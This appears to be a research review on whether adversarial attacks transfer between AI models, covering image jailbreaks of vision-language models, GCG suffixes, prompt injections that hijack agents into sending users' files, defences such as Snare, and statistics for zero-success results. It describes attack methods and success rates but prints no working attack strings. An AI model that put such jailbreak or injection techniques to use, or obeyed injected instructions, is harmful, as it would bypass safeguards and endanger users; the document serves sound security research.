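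They also admit that they have no definition of "highly similar". The two-stage model began with exactly the same parts as its relatives, and most people would have called it similar before seeing the result. If two models only count as similar once an attack has transferred between them, no result can disprove the rule that attacks transfer between similar models.

### A disputed report of transfer

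Earlier in 2024, Niu and colleagues reported the opposite result. They optimised images on three versions of the VLM MiniGPT-4 and claimed that these also jailbroke four other open models, including LLaVA and InstructBLIP. They used AdvBench too, so the choice of requests doesn't explain the disagreement.

In an appendix, Schaeffer and colleagues say they aren't sure what explains the discrepancy and offer several conjectures, mostly about scoring. Niu and colleagues judged answers by a list of refusal phrases, so an image that made the model produce nonsense would have scored well. They also counted as successes answers that merely repeated the harmful request or partly described the picture. The descriptions matter because some of their searches started from a picture of something dangerous, such as a grenade, paired with a request on the same subject.

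Niu and colleagues also didn't report a baseline for how often the target models answered harmfully without the attack. Their success rate of about 25% on LLaVA is close to what Schaeffer and colleagues saw on their own VLMs with no attack. The appendix goes beyond conjecture in one case, where Schaeffer and colleagues gave LLaVA, with no image, a prompt that Niu and colleagues had printed as an example of strong transfer. The answer was almost the same.

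That rules out the example as evidence of transfer, but one example doesn't show what happened in the other tests. Schaeffer and colleagues don't report the more direct check of using their own judge to compare the disputed images with an ordinary photograph. Still, without a baseline, the original numbers can't establish transfer, so they are weak evidence against the later zero transfer rates.

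### Raw inputs and internal representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues try to explain in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) why image jailbreaks fail to transfer when attacks on classifiers and text-suffix attacks often do. They propose that attacks on a model's raw input can transfer, while attacks on its internal representations, the numbers it computes as it processes the input, usually can't. Two of the five researchers also worked on the 2024 study, so this is not an independent check.

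They prove this for a simple case. Suppose a network computes $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation of the input, a list of $H$ numbers, and $w$ holds the weights of its last layer. A second network has the representation $\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $\tilde w = Q^{\top} w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix such as a rotation. The two networks always give the same output, because

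$$\tilde w \cdot \tilde\phi(x) = w^{\top} Q\, Q^{-1} \phi(x) = w \cdot \phi(x) .$$

Any change to $x$ therefore affects both equally. But if the attacker adds a vector $d$ to the representation, the first output changes by $w \cdot d$ and the second by $w \cdot (Qd)$, which usually differ.

For example, suppose the first network has the representation (2, 1) and the weights (1, 0), which give an output of 2. The second network rotates both by 90 degrees, so its representation is (−1, 2) and its weights are (0, 1), and its output is still 2. An attacker who adds (−3, 0) to the representation lowers the first network's output to −1, but the same addition leaves the second network's output at 2.

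With many dimensions, a miss like this is typical. If $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection and $d$ is the best attack of its length on the first network, the second network suffers on average

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

of the effect, ignoring its direction. For $H = 4096$, the size of the representations in some of the language models they tested, that is 1.2%. Half the time, the effect is in the wrong direction.

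The experiments mostly fit the theory. Gupta and colleagues trained ten copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting points. Perturbations to the images transferred between copies, but perturbations added after an inner layer rarely did, except in some cases at the first layer. However, the perturbation budgets were very large. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the largest budget, 1.0, would let an attack replace the whole image, so transfer at that budget is weak evidence of shared weaknesses.

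For language models, they optimised soft prompts, which are lists of numbers given to the model in place of its internal codes for tokens. These almost never worked on an independently trained model. Many also worked poorly on the model they were optimised on, and the team list this instability as a limitation.

This failure is not very surprising, since the same numbers can stand for different things in different models, much as token IDs do. As a graded control, the team fine-tuned one Llama model on three datasets and saved it at several points, which gave 13 closely related versions. Soft prompts often transferred between these versions at full strength. When two versions read the same text, their representations had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently trained models.

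A second similarity measure, CKA, was above 0.99 for the related versions but also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs. CKA compares how two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another, and a rotation leaves that arrangement unchanged. In the example above, the two networks would be identical by CKA even though the attack on one has no effect on the other, so CKA is a poor predictor of this kind of transfer.

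The step from these results to image jailbreaks is less certain, because a picture is raw input too. If two VLMs gave the same answer to every combination of picture and text, then by the proof, image jailbreaks would transfer perfectly between them. Gupta and colleagues argue that text is the real input of these models, and that pictures act more like disturbances to the language model's activations, because the connector inserts them there. The value of this analogy depends on whether connectors differ from model to model.

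They have some evidence for this. By cosine similarity, no two of the VLMs they compared represented images similarly just after the connector, but those with the same language model did by the last layer. The team also skipped the vision backbone and the connector, and optimised the connector's output directly on the language model. These attacks did transfer. Both findings point to the connector, which is also what distinguishes the two-stage model from related models. But what transferred was a set of numbers inside the model, and the team did not show that any actual picture would produce them, so this wasn't a transferable image jailbreak.

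In another test, they ran GCG without an image on pairs of VLMs from the same collection as the 2024 study, then tried each suffix on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the target, and seemed highest on models that shared a language model with the source. So jailbreaks can transfer between these VLMs, and a judge can detect the transfer. However, some targets had language models closely related to the source's, so the comparison with images favors text more than it appears to.

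The account is also hard to reconcile with a result from Rando and colleagues (2024). They found that image jailbreaks transferred poorly between VLMs of a different type, which process images and text together from the start and have no separate connector. Gupta and colleagues suggest that these models also represent images differently from one another, but they didn't measure this.

### Too much freedom in the image

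The 2024 paper had offered a simpler explanation: an image gives the search too many ways to succeed. A GCG suffix has 20 tokens from a vocabulary of up to 160,000, so there are up to about $10^{104}$ possible suffixes. A 512-by-512-pixel image has three colour values per pixel, each with 256 levels, so there are about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$ possible images. With so many options, the search might easily find an image that exploits quirks of one model, or of eight models at once. This would explain why attacking eight models was no harder than attacking one.

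The number of possible images alone can't be the reason, however, because attacks on image classifiers have nearly as much freedom. Even under a budget of 16/255, an attack can change a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels in about $10^{229{,}000}$ ways, and many such attacks transfer well. In the earlier case on targeted attacks, even images optimised with no budget transferred well, though random resizing restrained the search. The explanation therefore more plausibly concerns which of the possible images the search reaches.

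### Later attacks with a different goal

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, examined perturbations that had failed to transfer to commercial models. The perturbations looked much like uniform noise and contained few recognisable details. The target models called the pictures "blurry" or "abstract" in 6% to 76% of failed attacks, depending on the model and the method. So those images had some effect on the target, which a success rate near zero would have hidden.

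The team then designed an attack that puts more recognisable detail into the image, and reported success rates of 95% on GPT-4o, 78% on Gemini 2.0 and 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one comparison, the variant with the lowest loss on the source models transferred worst, so source loss was again a poor predictor of transfer.

These figures don't contradict the zeros from 2024, because the goal was different. The attack tries to make a model describe one picture as if it were another, and it succeeds if the two descriptions have a similarity score above 0.3. A model can mistake a street for a beach without answering any request it should refuse. The 0.3 threshold is also fairly low. When the team required the description to contain every keyword for the chosen picture, the success rate fell to 13%, 11% and 3%.

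*Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (2026) tests transfer between three open VLMs but scores the answers with classifiers for toxic language. These classifiers can count an insulting answer as a success even if it would help nobody do harm, and they might miss dangerous instructions that are politely worded.

### A later attack with the same goal

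In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) share the 2024 study's goal of finding one image that makes many models answer many harmful requests. They report substantial transfer from a single source model, Qwen2-VL. Their method restricts the kinds of pattern the search can use and replaces the cross-entropy loss with a loss that rewards answers close in meaning to the expected answer.

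They also removed parts of the attack one at a time, which comes close to testing the freedom explanation. The table shows how often a language-model judge found that the answer satisfied a harmful request from AdvBench. The "text only" column matters because the attack seems to both change the wording of the request and add an image.

| Model | No attack | Text only | Unrestricted image | Restricted image, cross-entropy | Full attack |
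|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (source) | 0.4% | 10.2% | 63.3% | 57.7% | 72.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 27.7% | 51.5% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.0% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 2.9% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V | 2.1% | 2.1% | 9.4% | 17.3% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 80.0% | 88.9% | 92.9% |

The image contributes almost nothing to the LLaVA result, which appears to show the best transfer in the table, because the text alone succeeds 91.2% of the time. Comparing the result with the "no attack" column would have made the image appear to add more than 70 points.

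On the other three targets, the text alone succeeds 4% of the time on average and the full attack 46%, so the image matters. The unrestricted image reaches only 13%, although it works on the source nearly as often as the full attack. With the restrictions and the old loss, the average is 24%. These results support the idea that too much freedom hurts transfer, but much of the gain comes from the new loss, which loosens the goal instead of restricting the image.

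The older attacks that Cui and colleagues reran for comparison are less informative than they appear. UMK succeeded on 70% of the AdvBench requests on its source model and about 5% on the other models, roughly the rate with no attack. This agrees with the 2024 zeros. VAJM averaged about 6% on the other models, but it succeeded only 0.4% of the time on its source model, so there was no working attack to transfer.

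The evidence on commercial models is weaker. Across three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, average success rose from 20% without the attack to 32% with it. Judging by the percentages, each model was tested on only about 50 requests, so the gain on any one of them could be chance, although success rose on all three. These models were also not given a text-only test, and the LLaVA row shows how much difference such a test can make.

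Shapes resembling letters may help explain why this attack transfers. They appear in the images made with restrictions, while images made without restrictions look like noise. *VEAttack* (2025) reports similar word-shaped marks in the sky of one of Li and colleagues' images. VLMs learn to read text in pictures, so different models may well respond to such shapes in similar ways. FigStep, an older method, puts readable text into the picture and needs no gradients. In the same experiments by Cui and colleagues, it averaged 67% on the unseen models for another set of requests, compared with 71% for the optimised image and 41% with no attack.

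This may also reconcile the new result with Gupta and colleagues' account, which notes that several earlier successful attacks made meaningful changes to the image. The effect of a noise image depends on how one particular connector translates it, while letters and shapes have much the same effect on every model that can recognize them. Nobody has yet tested this explanation directly, for example by measuring how similarly the source and target models represent the new images. Cui and colleagues used none of the models from the 2024 study, so it isn't known whether their attack would transfer where the earlier one failed.

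## Prompt injections in 2026: transfer within a model family as the control

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email that tells the agent to send the user's files to a stranger. In a 2026 test, injections optimised on a small model from the Qwen family rarely worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but they often worked on larger Qwen models. Transfer within the family was a positive control for the near-zero rates outside it. A defence paper from the same year is harder to interpret because it reports zero transfer even between a model and a fine-tuned copy of it.

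### The agent test

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr used AgentDojo, which simulates office work, banking, travel booking and team chat. The agent receives an ordinary task from its user and encounters the injection in a message or document while working on it. A program then checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's task, for example by looking in the simulated outbox for the email the attacker wanted sent. This avoids the errors that language model judges make in jailbreak studies.

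The team paired user tasks with attacker tasks to make 80 test cases. They used GCG to optimise 30 tokens placed around a plainly worded instruction, either separately for each pair (single-task) or once over 18 training pairs (universal). They ran each search with four random seeds and tried each injection six times, because an agent can behave differently from run to run. On the source model, Qwen3-4B, single-task injections worked in 23.0% of attempts and universal ones in 24.1%.

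For the transfer test, they chose 20 pairs where the attack had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried the same injections on seven other models.

| Model | Single-task | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

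The universal injections succeeded less often than the single-task ones on the source model but transferred better. Their success rate on Qwen3-32B was about three quarters of their rate on the source model, compared with two fifths for the single-task injections.

### Choosing attacks that worked on the source

Over all 80 pairs, transferred GCG injections worked on GPT-5 less than 1% of the time, but more than three quarters of the attempts on the source model had failed, so most of these injections had little chance of working anywhere. The result below 2% on the selected pairs is better evidence, because those injections had worked on at least one model.

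Selection also makes the source rate look too high. Suppose each injection works in 10% of runs on both the source and the target. Each has a 47% chance ($1-0.9^6$) of working at least once in six runs on the source, which is enough to be selected. The selected injections average a 21% success rate (0.10/0.47) in those same six runs, but their rate on the target is still 10%. About half the effect seems to disappear in transfer, although the two models are equally vulnerable.

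The paper doesn't mention rerunning the selected injections on the source model, Qwen3-4B, so the fall from 61.3% to 24.7% probably overstates the loss. A rerun would remove this selection bias. The bias can't explain why the same injections did so much worse on GPT-5 than on Qwen3-32B, because neither model was used in the selection.

### What success on the larger Qwen models rules out

The optimised tokens look like noise, and they have to survive conversion to text, storage in a simulated document and conversion back to tokens. The team used the usual re-encoding filter and allowed only printable ASCII characters. Success on Qwen3-32B shows that the injections still work after these steps on a model with different parameters, and that the checking program can detect a success on a model other than the source. Because transfer persisted on a Qwen model with almost 60 times as many parameters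 as the source, size alone is unlikely to explain the failures outside the family.

The rates within the family are weaker evidence about the optimised tokens. Each injection also contains the attacker's instruction in plain words, and on Qwen3-4B that instruction alone worked about 25% of the time in the chat setting and 20% in banking, but almost never in the other two settings. The transfer comparison has no such baseline for the larger Qwen models, so part of the 24.7% may come from the instruction alone. The control still tests delivery and scoring, but it doesn't show how much of the optimised tokens' effect transferred.

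The comparison also mixes family with resistance to attack, because every target outside the Qwen family was a commercial model. The team attacked GPT-5 directly with TAP, in which one language model writes injections and revises them using the target's responses. Even this direct attack worked in at most 4.7% of attempts, so a transfer rate below 2% is a smaller shortfall than the Qwen figures suggest. The TAP result also shows that an injection can reach GPT-5 and register as a success. The paper reports no direct attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5-mini. A weakly defended open model from another family would have helped separate the two explanations, but the team did not test transfer to Gemma3-4B, which it attacked directly.

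The control also doesn't show that the search was strong. When the team replaced GCG's gradient-guided token proposals with random ones, the success rate on two of the four settings was about 33%, compared with 25% for ordinary GCG. They attribute this to a loss so irregular that its gradient helps little. A bug in the gradient code could produce the same pattern. Reproducing a published GCG result would have helped to rule that out, but the paper doesn't report doing so. The team also acknowledges that they used only one source model and that optimising on several might have improved transfer between families.

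### A zero between a model and its fine-tuned copy

A fine-tuned copy is even more similar to the original model than a larger model from the same family is. *Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested copies made with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, here about 0.1% of the model or less.

Snare defends against jailbreak suffixes. Its training draws the attacker's search towards 100 rare pieces of text, called traps, so that the search either gets stuck or produces a suffix the defender can recognise. Du and colleagues optimised suffixes on the original versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, LLaMA-3-8B and Vicuna-13B, using an attack they call Transfer. The suffixes worked on those models, but their success rate was zero on the LoRA-adapted copies of all three. The researchers conclude that LoRA adaptation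 "fundamentally reshapes" the landscape that the attacker searches.

The zero depends partly on how the paper defines attack success rate, which excludes any jailbreak whose prompt contains a trap because the defender could trace it. Transfer, run directly on the defended models, has a reported success rate of 0% on each, yet another table lists 91 successful jailbreaks, all traced. With 100 requests on each of three models, that is about 30% of attempts, compared with 69% without the defence, so the defence more than halved jailbreaks but did not come close to eliminating them. The paper also states that suffixes optimised on the LoRA copies fail on those same copies, which is hard to reconcile with the 91 jailbreaks unless the traced ones count as failures.

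This exclusion probably doesn't explain the zero transfer rate from the original models to the copies. A search on an undefended model shouldn't favor traps, and in one test with GCG on 25 requests, none of the suffixes contained one. The scoring could have hidden partial successes, though. The judge rated answers from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counted as a success, so an answer rated 4, which the rubric describes as containing explicitly prohibited or unsafe content, was a failure.

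### The missing ordinary copy

Every LoRA copy in the transfer test had Snare's trap training. The obvious control is a copy trained with the same LoRA settings and the same ordinary instruction data but without the traps. If suffixes from the original model still worked on that copy, the zero transfer rate would be due to the defence. If they failed too, the cause could be fine-tuning in general or a fault in how the code loads and prompts the copies.

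The paper's ablation doesn't fill this gap, because Du and colleagues removed one or two of the four trap losses at a time, never all four. They also tested GCG directly on the resulting models instead of testing transfer, and its success rate was zero on every version.

Evidence from other fine-tuned models makes it unlikely that LoRA alone produced the zero transfer rate. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) optimised attacks on eight released chat models and tried them on five fine-tuned copies of each. One copy was trained on Dolly, the instruction dataset that Snare also uses to preserve ordinary abilities. The table gives average transfer rates for two of the models that appear in both papers. Guiding-GCG seems to be the attack that Du and colleagues call Transfer.

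| Attack on the original model | Copies of Qwen2.5-7B | Copies of Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 30.0% | 12.4% |
| Guiding-GCG | 35.8% | 29.4% |
| PGP | 86.2% | 75.8% |

Tan and colleagues count an attack as transferred only if it works on both models, and they divide by all attempts, including those that failed on the original. That choice makes their figures conservative, although they don't subtract harmful answers that a copy would give without an attack. The copies came from standard fine-tuning, which usually changes many more parameters than LoRA does, so an ordinary LoRA copy would probably be at least as vulnerable.

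An ordinary copy would also have tested the prompt format. That check might have been useful, because in Snare's tests of general ability, the original Vicuna-13B scored 8.8% on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing gives about 25%. The format or the scoring was probably wrong in at least that test.

### Adaptive attacks and misleading gradients

The transfer attack was not adapted to the defence, since its search used only the original model. The only attack Du and colleagues adapted was GCG, run directly on a defended Qwen model. They let the attacker avoid some or all of the traps and, in a separate test, let the search run for up to 4,000 steps. The success rate stayed at zero in all of these tests.

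GCG was a weak choice for this test because it had worked on only 28% of requests against the undefended Qwen model, compared with 89% for Transfer. Running Transfer on the defended models while forbidding the traps would be more informative. Without the traps, the attack might fail, or might find other suffixes that produce a similar number of jailbreaks, none of them traceable.

The longer searches had not converged either. The average loss was 1.19 after 1,000 steps, 1.07 after 2,000 and 0.95 after 4,000, so each doubling lowered it by about 0.12. Du and colleagues take the zero success rate as evidence that more steps mainly use more of the attacker's compute. This may be true in practice, but the loss was still falling, so the result doesn't rule out a working suffix.

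Gradient masking is a serious possibility here because the defence is designed to make gradients misleading. One of its training losses pushes the gradient to rank a trap above every other replacement token.

However, masking on the copy can't directly explain why suffixes from the original model fail, because the search that produced them never used the copy's gradient. With Ensemble Everything Everywhere, attacks made on a version without the masking component worked better than attacks made directly on the full defense. If Snare had only hidden the gradient and left the model's answers unchanged, the old suffixes should have kept working. If the code delivered them correctly, then the copy responds to them differently than the original does. Masking could still hide other suffixes that work on the copy but that a search on the original model wouldn't be expected to find.

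Another LoRA defence shows how large the gap between transferred and direct attacks can be. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) trains models to represent harmful requests differently from other models. The same set of GCG attacks from 19 other models succeeded against Mistral-7B 36% of the time before this training and about 1% after it. Filtering for attacks that succeeded on their source model matters less in this comparison, because attacks that never worked lower both figures.

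They then ran five kinds of attack directly on the defended models. On two models with 14 billion parameters, transferred attacks worked at most 0.4% of the time, but a gradient attack on the numbers that represent each token still succeeded 40–88% of the time. This shows that the models can still give harmful answers and that a gradient search can elicit them. It doesn't prove that a working suffix exists, because no typed text can produce the altered numbers. Snare's evaluation has no comparable test.

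Wertheizer and colleagues also struggle to show which part of their training causes the near-zero transfer. When they switched off the loss they call the core of the defence, transfer to Mistral was still 0.0%, although the model refused many more harmless requests.

### When a family baseline misleads

Models in one family often share a tokenizer and a chat template, so a within-family test can miss errors that affect only other families. In the agent study, for example, TAP could not run on Gemma3-4B because the available software had no suitable template for Gemma's tool calls. If software instead used the wrong template without warning, the agent might never call a tool, and every injection would fail.

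To check for this, AgentDojo can give the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary user request. If the agent completes the task, its tool calls and the checking program work for that model. The researcher still has to compare the injected text with what the model received, because this check doesn't use the injection.

The opposite difficulty is that closely related models may not share attacks at all. In the earlier chat-model study, suffixes failed to transfer between two sizes of Llama-2, but many had never worked on the model they were built on. *LARGO* (2025), which proposes a rival to GCG, avoids that flaw by transferring only successful suffixes. It found that GCG suffixes from Llama-2-7B worked 5.13% of the time on Llama-2-13B and 3.85% of the time on Qwen 2.5-14B. These percentages match 4 and 3 successes out of 78, so the family advantage is one suffix. LARGO's own attack transferred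 more often, but at the same rate of 13.10% to both targets.

In Snare's tests on other models, suffixes from the undefended Qwen-2.5-7B worked 3% of the time on Qwen2-14B and 25% on Yi-1.5-9B, a model from a different developer. Yi may be easier to attack, or it may be more willing to answer harmful requests without any suffix, which the table can't rule out because it gives no baseline. A researcher who used Qwen2-14B as the within-family control would have found almost no transfer and might have suspected a bug, even though the same suffixes seemed to work on Yi.

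The family name is therefore a rough guide to which models are vulnerable to the same attacks. Wertheizer and colleagues found that GCG transferred better between models of the same family when their internal representations were more similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Between families the correlation was −0.34, so this similarity would be a poor way to choose a control from another family. If transfer to another model in the family is close to zero, the researcher can try models more closely related to the source, as in the image-jailbreak study, starting with an ordinary fine-tuned copy of the source.

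## How much a count of zero can show

If the attack code works, every input reaches the target intact and the judge makes no mistakes, then zero successes are evidence about the models. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of independent trials, which is often much smaller than the number of answers collected.

### The upper limit

If each trial succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of no success in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. If the true rate is 2%, the chance of no success is 60% in 25 trials and 13% in 100 trials.

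The exact one-sided 95% upper limit is the success rate at which a zero would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} .$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is −2.996, so the limit is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) credits it to papers by Louis in 1981 and by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to doctors who read reports of operations without complications, provided there were more than 30 patients. With fewer trials, the exact formula is better.

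| Trials, all failures | Exact limit | 3/n | Chance of zero if the true rate is 2% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | – | 98% | 90% |
| 3 | 63% | 100% | 94% | 73% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 82% | 35% |
| 25 | 11.3% | 12% | 60% | 7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 13% | under 0.01% |

The usual error bar is useless for a count of zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting a standard error with every evaluation score, which for a success rate $\hat p$ is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. At a count of zero this formula gives an error of zero, even after only three trials. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) makes this objection and recommends other intervals. The code printed in that paper gives two-sided intervals, so for 0 successes in 25 trials the upper end is 13.7% (exact method)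 or 13.3% (Wilson's method) instead of the one-sided 11.3%. These figures differ mostly by convention, because a two-sided 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance on each side instead of 5% on one side.

The probability that the true rate is below the 11.3% limit isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what was known beforehand, and with a count of zero the prior matters a lot. In an example that Winkler and colleagues discuss, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives a limit of 1.8%, but the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. With a prior based on that history, the 95% bound is 0.11%. Prior knowledge can also make a zero less convincing. If an attack has transferred to many similar models about 20% of the time, ten failures on a new model would happen 11% of the time at that rate, so they are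 weak evidence that the new model is different.

### What counts as one trial

The formula assumes independent trials, but 25 prompts that share one suffix are not independent. If the search produced a poor suffix, all 25 are likely to fail together. Ecologists call the mistake of treating such trials as independent pseudoreplication, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies the term to model evaluation.

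The right unit depends on the claim. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an attack success rate is only an estimate of some probability, and that researchers should define that probability first. The same zero can be an estimate of several. Take a test with one source model, one target model and 25 requests:

| Claim | Independent trials | Limit after a zero |
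|---|---|---|
| This suffix rarely works on similar requests | 25 requests | 11.3% |
| This search rarely finds suffixes that transfer from this source to this target | 3 suffixes | 63% |
| Suffixes rarely transfer between models of this kind | 1 pair of models | 95% |

In the second row, a suffix counts as transferring if it works on at least one of the 25 requests. After three failures, more than half of all suffixes from this search could still transfer.

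Each mean of zero in the tests by Meade and colleagues is based on 225 answers. If those answers were independent, the upper limit on the true rate would be 1.3%. But they came from nine suffixes, and the limit for nine independent trials is 28%.

For the average success rate over suffixes and requests, treating each suffix as a single trial is too pessimistic, because a suffix can work on some requests and fail on others. Survey statisticians handle such cases with the design effect,

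$$1 + (m-1)\rho ,$$

where $m$ is the number of attempts in each group and $\rho$ measures how similar outcomes are within a group, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the total number of attempts by the design effect gives a rough number of independent ones.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect in real evaluations. A model's score on 100 maths problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants each of ten templates. In the second case, a nominal 95% interval that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time. The value of $\rho$ was about 0.74. For a set of programming tasks, $\rho$ was 0.037, and drawing 40 tasks from two software repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation by only 25%.

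A count of zero makes $\rho$ impossible to estimate, because every group has the same result. Miller's standard error for grouped data doesn't help, since it is also zero. The estimate of $\rho$ has to come from other results, which is how Qiu handles evaluations with too few groups.

In the reproduction by Meade and colleagues, three chat-model suffixes worked on 85%, 35% and 31% of the Llama-2 requests they were optimised on, which implies a $\rho$ of about 0.3. With three suffixes and 25 requests each, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.3 = 8.2, so the 75 attempts are equivalent to about nine independent ones. If none succeed, the upper limit on the transfer rate is about 28%, compared with 4% if all 75 were independent. Three suffixes give only a crude estimate of $\rho$, and its value may differ on a target model. Applying the design effect to a zero count is also an approximation, because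 the design effect describes variance.

Repeated runs of the same injection shouldn't be counted as independent trials. If a researcher tries 20 injections six times each and all 120 runs fail, the upper limit on the share of injections that work at least once in six runs is 14%, rather than the 2.5% that 120 independent trials would give. The steps of one search shouldn't be counted separately either. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, treats an adaptive attack with several passes as a single trial with its own budget.

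Without an attack, Nguyen and colleagues measured a success rate of zero on Llama 2 with one answer per request, and a rate of one half with 100 answers per request. These results are compatible because extra answers per request change the quantity being measured. If every answer had a 0.7% chance of success, about half the requests would succeed within 100 answers, and a single answer to each of 50 requests would still give zero successes about 70% of the time.

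### Source success and conditional transfer

Write $s$ for source success, $t$ for the transfer rate among attacks that worked on the source, and $u$ for the share of failed attacks that work on the target anyway. The success rate on the target over all attacks is

$$s\,t + (1-s)\,u .$$

The last term is often small, so a low overall rate can come from a low $s$ or a low $t$. With $s$ = 10%, $t$ = 50% and $u$ = 0, only 5% of all attacks work on the target, even though half of those that work on the source model transfer. If you try 20 attacks, there is a 36% chance that none will work on the target.

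If only one of three attacks worked on the source, the transfer test had one trial. If that trial fails, the upper limit on $t$ is still 95%, so the result shows almost nothing about whether the models share the weakness. This happened with the suffixes that Meade and colleagues optimised on two Llama 2 chat models together. They ask future studies to report results over an explicit number of runs. For transfer, the number of attacks that worked on the source is just as important.

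The same arithmetic helps with planning. To bring the limit on $t$ below 10%, a researcher needs 29 attacks that worked on the source and failed on the target. If a third of searches succeed, getting those 29 takes about 87 searches. Meade and colleagues allowed each search up to 24 hours, so 87 searches could take up to 87 days on one machine.

Some successes on the source model may also be luck. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) collected ten verdicts from automatic judges on each attack instead of one. Success rates fell by 12 to 24 points when all ten verdicts had to agree. The drop disappeared when they switched off the judge's randomness.

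The lower rates aren't necessarily the true ones, because requiring ten unanimous verdicts is strict. A judge that labels a harmful answer correctly 98% of the time would do so ten times in a row only 82% of the time. But a single mistaken verdict can put a failed attack into the transfer test. If 12 attacks seem to work on the source but four of them were judging errors, the limit on $t$ after a zero rises from 22% to 31%. Rerunning and rejudging the attacks on the source before the transfer test would catch most of these errors.

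### The chance that the code is broken

All these limits assume that the code works. Bayes' rule can show how much a zero should change confidence in that assumption. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a new attack implementation has a 30% chance of containing a serious bug, and that such a bug always produces zero transfer. A working attack also gives zero 40% of the time, because the models may not share the weakness or the test may be too small to detect it. After a zero,

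$$P(\text{bug} \mid \text{zero}) = \frac{0.30 \times 1}{0.30 \times 1 + 0.70 \times 0.40} = \frac{0.30}{0.58} \approx 52\% .$$

The researcher now tries to reproduce a published result. Working code passes this check 90% of the time, and broken code passes 10% of the time. If the code passes,

$$P(\text{bug} \mid \text{zero, pass}) = \frac{0.52 \times 0.10}{0.52 \times 0.10 + 0.48 \times 0.90} \approx 11\% .$$

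If it fails, the chance of a bug rises to 91%.

The 40% depends partly on the size of the test. Suppose instead that the researcher has good reason to expect a true transfer rate of 2%. A working attack then gives zero transfers in 25 trials 60% of the time, and the chance of a bug after a zero is 42%. In 100 trials, it gives zero only 13% of the time, and the chance of a bug is 76%. A zero in a larger test sets a tighter upper limit on the transfer rate if the code works, but an unexpected zero is also stronger evidence of a bug.

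The chance that a bug remains after the reproduction passes depends more on how often broken code passes than on how often working code does. If broken code passed 30% of the time instead of 10%, that chance would be 26% instead of 11%. If broken code still passed 10% of the time but working code passed only 70% of the time instead of 90%, the chance would be 13%. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes an extreme version in the screening of newborns for a disorder that affects 1 in 250,000. If the test never gives a false positive, a baby who tests positive certainly has the disorder. With one false positive in 13,000 tests, the chance is 4.9%. If the test also detected only 90% of affected babies instead of 100%, the chance would fall only to 4.5%.

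Researchers rarely know how often broken code would pass a check, but they could plant known bugs and count how many the check misses. If the check misses none of ten planted bugs, the upper limit on its miss rate is 26%. Winkler and colleagues warn against using such a limit in Bayes' rule as if it were the best estimate. In the newborn case, the limit on the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance of disease, while their best estimate gave 5.3%. For ten planted bugs, a prior that treats all miss rates as equally likely gives an estimate of 1/12, or about 8%. These figures are only useful if the planted bugs resemble the ones researchers make by accident.

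### Checks with the same blind spot

A second check with the same pass rates would seem to reduce the chance of a bug from 11% to 1.3%. That calculation multiplies the two pass rates for broken code, 10% × 10%, which is valid only if the checks miss bugs independently. In general,

$$P(\text{both pass} \mid \text{bug}) = P(\text{first passes} \mid \text{bug}) \times P(\text{second passes} \mid \text{bug, first passes}) .$$

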